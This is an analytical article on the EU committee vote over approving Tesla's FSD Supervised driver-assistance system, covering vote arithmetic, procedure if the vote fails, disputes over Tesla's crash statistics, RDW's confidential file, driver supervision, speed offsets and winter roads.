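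The proposal changed when RDW approved modifications that Tesla had requested, including a lower speed offset, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* on 3 November. A week later the Netherlands sent the Commission a revised list of changes. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission wrote that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval, and began preparing a draft decision.

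Faisal (2026) noted in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the December meeting moved from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th, and that nobody gave a reason. The meeting's draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. On 4 December Tabarot, the French transport minister, said France would vote in favour.

### Counting the votes

Approval needs votes in favor from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, or about 293 million people. An abstention counts toward neither total, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

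If the twelve countries vote in line with their national decisions, Tesla will have votes representing 129 million people. That would leave it three countries and 164 million people short, and the population requirement is much harder to meet. If every member state except France, Germany, Spain and Poland voted yes, Tesla would have 23 countries but only 47% of the population.

France raises the total to 13 countries and 43.9%. Germany, which hasn't accepted the Dutch approval but has said it favours a rapid European decision, would raise it to 14 countries and 62.4%. Any one of Spain, Poland or Romania could then complete the majority. Without them, Tesla would need at least two smaller countries, such as Portugal and Greece.

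France and Germany matter even more as potential opponents. To block a decision, at least four countries with more than 35% of the population must withhold their support. France and Germany have almost 34% between them, so they could have stopped the approval with Sweden, which had also withheld its support, and any fourth country. If both vote yes, blocking the approval would take almost all of the 13 countries that have neither accepted it nor promised their support, which together have 37.6% of the population.

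### What happens if the vote fails

Accounts conflict on what would happen if the vote failed. Claims Journal carried a Reuters report that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, and Jakobi wrote that they would expire after six months if the draft failed. In November 2025, RDW said that without a majority the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other countries could still adopt it.

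The difference is between a failed vote and a formal refusal. The TCMV votes on a draft decision written by the Commission. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the general rules for such votes, and Article 83 of the vehicle regulation applies them to this committee. On a draft that authorises the exemption, the vote can go three ways:

- With a qualified majority in favour, the Commission must adopt the draft, and the system gets EU-wide approval.
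- With a qualified majority against, the Commission may not adopt the draft.
- If neither side has a qualified majority, the committee has delivered "no opinion". Article 83 stops the Commission from adopting the draft at this stage too.

After a negative vote or no opinion, the Commission can bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months. It can also take the original draft to an appeal committee of member states within one month, a step the European Commission (2016) called rather exceptional. If the appeal committee can't reach a majority either way, the Commission may still adopt the draft. It has often done so on other subjects. According to Parltrack, the appeal committee gave no opinion on any of the 12 drafts it discussed in 2018, all in health and consumer policy, and the Commission adopted 11 of them.

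None of these outcomes revokes the Dutch approval by itself. Article 39(7) applies only if the Commission adopts a decision refusing authorisation, and that decision must also go through the committee procedure. RDW was therefore right about a vote that produces no majority. The warnings from Reuters and Jakobi hold only if the Commission then formally refuses authorisation. In that case, RDW would have to revoke its approval six months after the decision, and the other countries' acceptances would lose their basis.

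Even then, dealers in any country that had accepted the approval could sell cars built under it before it lapsed. Article 39 doesn't address software that owners received as an update, so it is unclear whether Tesla would have to switch the system off in cars already on the road. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission. Without a majority either way, FSD Supervised could remain legal in Italy and unapproved in neighbouring Austria for years.

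## The case against approval, and where the evidence stands

ETSC, the Brussels road-safety group, asked EU transport ministers in June 2026 not to accept the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered its safety questions in public. Sweden's road administration wanted a no vote unless Tesla removed the speed offset. Finland's transport agency worried about icy and winding roads. France opposed the system in its original form and promised its support only on 4 December. ETSC doubts that RDW's evidence is good enough, that drivers can supervise such a system for months, and that a closed committee should decide, though it says it doesn't object to the technology in principle.

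### Is the system at least as safe?

In its letter to the ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), ETSC asked for independent proof that the system improves safety and adds no new risks. ETSC had earlier cited the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, which found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevents crashes. ETSC concludes that nobody has shown a benefit beyond that of the automatic braking and lane-departure systems that EU law already requires.

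This is a good answer to Musk's claim that delay costs lives, but it doesn't refute RDW, which had to find only equivalent safety.

Tesla has claimed far more than equivalence. In 2025 its finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, compared only airbag crashes on both sides, the factor fell from ten to about three.

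Benedetti warned that even the factor of three doesn't measure how safe the software is. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so the Teslas have more modern safety equipment. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla also doesn't count crashes that happen more than five seconds after the system switches off, while the US government requires manufacturers to report those that happen up to 30 seconds after. Since November 2025 Tesla has left Autopilot out of the figures and claimed a factor of seven, but it still compares mismatched crashes.

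Tesla also sent RDW a link to these figures in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026). Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides with the factor of seven and a claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, about four-fifths of annual US road deaths. The estimate assumes that Teslas running FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

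RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". A Norwegian official told Tesla owners that the company's figures were "self-produced" and hard to match with official ones. A Greek regulator was more easily persuaded and cited a large drop in accidents "from the other side of the Atlantic", though the Greek ministry wouldn't confirm that this claim came from Tesla.

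In April 2026 Tesla also sent regulators an "evidence dashboard" of European data, which seven traffic-safety researchers examined for a Reuters report (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla had compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving their cars. The FSD cars had covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few for a meaningful crash rate, so Tesla used proxies such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of the indicator. The researchers considered hard braking a tolerable proxy for danger but honking a poor one. Tesla stated in the small print that the results were not "causal estimates" (*Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, The News International, 2026).

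Tesla's later figures are more useful because they cover the months after ordinary owners got the system. They come from more than 100 million kilometres of driving between April and August in the first five countries to allow it. According to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self driving safety data ahead EU vote*, FSD-equipped cars had 12 collisions, nine of them off the highway, and manually driven cars had 627. FSD had a lower collision rate per kilometre if it accounted for more than about 2% of the distance, which it very probably did.

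But the gap looks implausibly large. If FSD covered a quarter of the distance, for example, its collision rate would be about one-seventeenth of the manual rate, whereas Tesla claims a factor of seven in the United States. Part of the gap probably comes from drivers switching the system off where driving is difficult. The counting may also contribute, if a collision is recorded as manual when the driver grabs the wheel just before it.

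A randomised trial would settle the point. Tesla could give FSD Supervised to half of a large group of willing owners, and give the other half a version that makes them hold the wheel and confirm each turn, as R171 requires in cities. Independent researchers would then count every crash above a fixed severity in both groups, whether or not the system was on. They would need roughly 300 crashes in each group to detect a crash rate a quarter higher in one of them. Owners in five countries had more than 600 collisions in five months, so the trial is feasible for ordinary collisions, though not for deaths.

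Without a trial, Tesla could at least adopt the methods of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads, counts crashes of the same severity for both, and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. ETSC's spokesperson, Dudley Curtis, suggested that Tesla "give the data to a university".

### The secret file

Outsiders can't check whether RDW's analysis was better than Tesla's dashboard, because RDW won't publish the analysis. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024, based on e-mails between Tesla and RDW. RDW says it is protecting Tesla's trade secrets on its own initiative, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Regulators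 in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, won't release their data either. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks publication would be in the public interest.

RDW has a reasonable case for keeping type-approval files confidential in general, since it issues about 50,000 approvals a year and manufacturers hand over sensitive designs to get them. With an ordinary approval, though, anyone can read the UN regulation and see what the product had to achieve. An exemption replaces part of that public standard with a finding of equivalence, and the reasons for that finding are in the confidential file. RDW could publish distances, crash counts and its definition of a "relevant incident" without revealing how Tesla's network works.

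The e-mails also give outsiders a reason to want to see the file. Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back the review, influenced some of the test methods, and disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work. The News International reported that RDW responded by proposing a less thorough review. Five experts on autonomous-vehicle regulation told Reuters that the conciliatory tone of RDW's messages made them worry about its impartiality. RDW answered that contact with manufacturers is routine and that it assesses all of them "objectively and independently".

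An offer to look less closely doesn't prove that RDW did so, and a review of more than 18 months was hardly a formality. But under type approval the manufacturer chooses the authority and pays for its work, and eleven other countries have now relied on the result.

### Does the driver keep watching?

ETSC argues that people supervise a system less well the more capable it appears. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't make the rules, found that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Fords using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free motorway system. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) reports that NTSB head Jennifer Homendy said such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements" and applied this finding to the whole industry.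 The case is therefore evidence about hands-free driving in general, with little bearing on Tesla's driver monitoring.

Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicle technology, drew a similar conclusion from testing FSD in the United States. He told WardsAuto that the system can handle long stretches of driving, which may give drivers a false sense of security, and that they then find it hard to take over again.

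Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, also pointed to a physical difficulty. A hands-off driver must first take hold of the wheel, which may be turning and on some Teslas has an unusual shape. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in each extra second this takes. The system can also react faster than a person, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes instead of waiting for them. An eye-tracking camera can't remove either problem. ETSC asked RDW to publish measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and to explain whether the car can detect a phone in the driver's hand.

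The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had four investigations open into FSD and Autopilot in May 2026. One covers dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Another covers at least nine incidents in fog, glare or other poor visibility, including a fatal crash. In June, according to ETSC (2026), the NTSB began investigating a crash in which a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. NBC News also found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel, and some owners have learned to fool the cabin camera (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

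RDW's reply that European cars run different software is fair for the red-light cases, because a fault in one version may be absent from another. ETSC asked whether RDW had looked into those cases, and RDW could answer that without revealing confidential information.

The reply is weaker on attention. Drivers get bored in both Europe and the United States, and the cars track their eyes in both places, so any European advantage would have to come from stricter enforcement and better preparation. Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on, and in November RDW approved tighter monitoring. RDW could test whether this is enough by comparing how often owners look away, and how fast they respond to warnings, in their first week and after six months.

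The European evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Drivers have filmed cars crossing solid lane markings in the Netherlands, and the Danish motoring association FDM found what it called a serious error. But a Danish regulator wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*, and Traficom thought the system often makes safer decisions than a person. Good test drives don't resolve ETSC's objection, because if ETSC is right, a system that makes a mistake once a month is harder to supervise than one that makes a mistake every day.

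### Speed limits

The original 50% offset let a driver set the car to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In April, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026), the Swedish Transport Administration told the TCMV to vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. An Estonian official shared the concern but said his country had approved the system because the driver stays responsible. Denmark's road authority also considered the driver responsible.

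According to Traficom's summary, Tesla justified the margin by saying that the car sometimes misreads a limit and would then drive too slowly, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Claims Journal reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found that the system often misreads limits. But misreading is a poor argument for always allowing a margin above the limit, because the margin also applies when the car reads the limit as higher than it is, and a driver can correct a slow car with the accelerator.

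Under the 10% maximum that RDW approved in November, a driver in a 50 km/h zone can set the car to 55 km/h. That raises its kinetic energy by 21%, compared with 125% at the old maximum. The lower maximum removes most of the danger from deliberate speeding, but it doesn't fully meet the Swedish demand or R171's ban on standing offsets. It also doesn't help much if the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h one and drives through it at 55 km/h.

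### Winter roads

Traficom asked what happens if the car loses grip at speed and the driver has to take over suddenly. It also asked about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills hide oncoming traffic. Tesla warns in its manual that the system works less well on very winding roads, yet the system will overtake on them. In the system's favour, Traficom noted that cars using it had coped with difficult weather in other markets and didn't need visible lane markings.

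Finland accepted the Dutch approval a week after RDW approved the November changes. The lower offset and stricter monitoring addressed some of the concerns on Traficom's list, but neither improves the cameras' view around bends. It would make sense for RDW to publish its extreme-weather test results for Nordic drivers.

### The name

The name "Full Self-Driving", even with "(Supervised)" added, encourages people to confuse the system with full automation. R171's introduction warns about this confusion, and the name is hard to reconcile with the regulation's ban on misleading descriptions. RDW approved the system under this name in April while stressing that it "is not self-driving".

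RDW says the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. This fixes the label, but owners also listen to Musk, whose remarks could undo some of the good the new name does. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla felt almost comfortable letting people text while driving.

### France and Germany change the arithmetic

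France first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, mainly because of speed and driver monitoring. In September it announced its own tests. The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, did not promise a yes vote until the November changes had addressed both concerns. Claims Journal reported that the ministry had also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France and a quick response to feedback from drivers there.

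Pressure may also have helped. Tesla owners had flooded Tabarot's social media page with messages, and his tone softened after he spoke to Musk, about a month before RDW approved the changes. The order of events doesn't show whether the pressure or the changes mattered more, but France got a safer product than the one it had refused.

Germany, which also pressed for changes, has called for a rapid European decision but stopped short of promising to vote yes. A single decision would spare it from judging the Dutch file alone. German carmakers might also benefit, because Traficom expects the EU to adapt its rules within about two years of authorising the exemption and open the technology to every manufacturer. It is unclear whether this influences the German government.

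### Who should decide?

An EU-wide exemption would oblige the Commission to propose matching changes to R171. ETSC therefore argues that a vote on one company's product would in effect set policy on hands-off driving in cities. The committee meets in private, and road-safety groups have no formal way to take part. On 30 April ETSC asked the Commission to hold public discussions and call a vote only once these had produced a consensus.

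ETSC is right that the vote is about more than Tesla, but it overstates how much the committee can settle, since WP.29 could still reject those changes. The committee's members also represent governments, which can explain their votes in public, as Tabarot did. Waiting for consensus would let a few opponents block the system indefinitely.

The best argument for the exemption route is that it can produce the kind of evidence that Norway and China found missing in Geneva. In just over two months, Dutch cars with FSD Supervised covered about thirteen times the distance in RDW's pre-approval data. ETSC itself wants "meaningful real-world safety evidence from Dutch roads", which nobody could have collected if the Netherlands had refused approval.

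This argument supports the Dutch approval better than an EU-wide one. The twelve countries that already allow the system are more than enough for a serious study, so gathering evidence doesn't require extending it to the other fifteen. Extending it would, however, end the differences between national rules, and would save lives sooner if Tesla's safety claims are true. If the Commission does authorise the system across the EU, it could do so on the condition that crash data is published.

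Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat failures of these systems like aviation incidents, because a software fault in one car is present in every car running the same version. In July a Swiss representative asked RDW whether it would analyse the data for countries that accept its approval. RDW said it would contact the authorities in such a country to discuss any problem that arose there.
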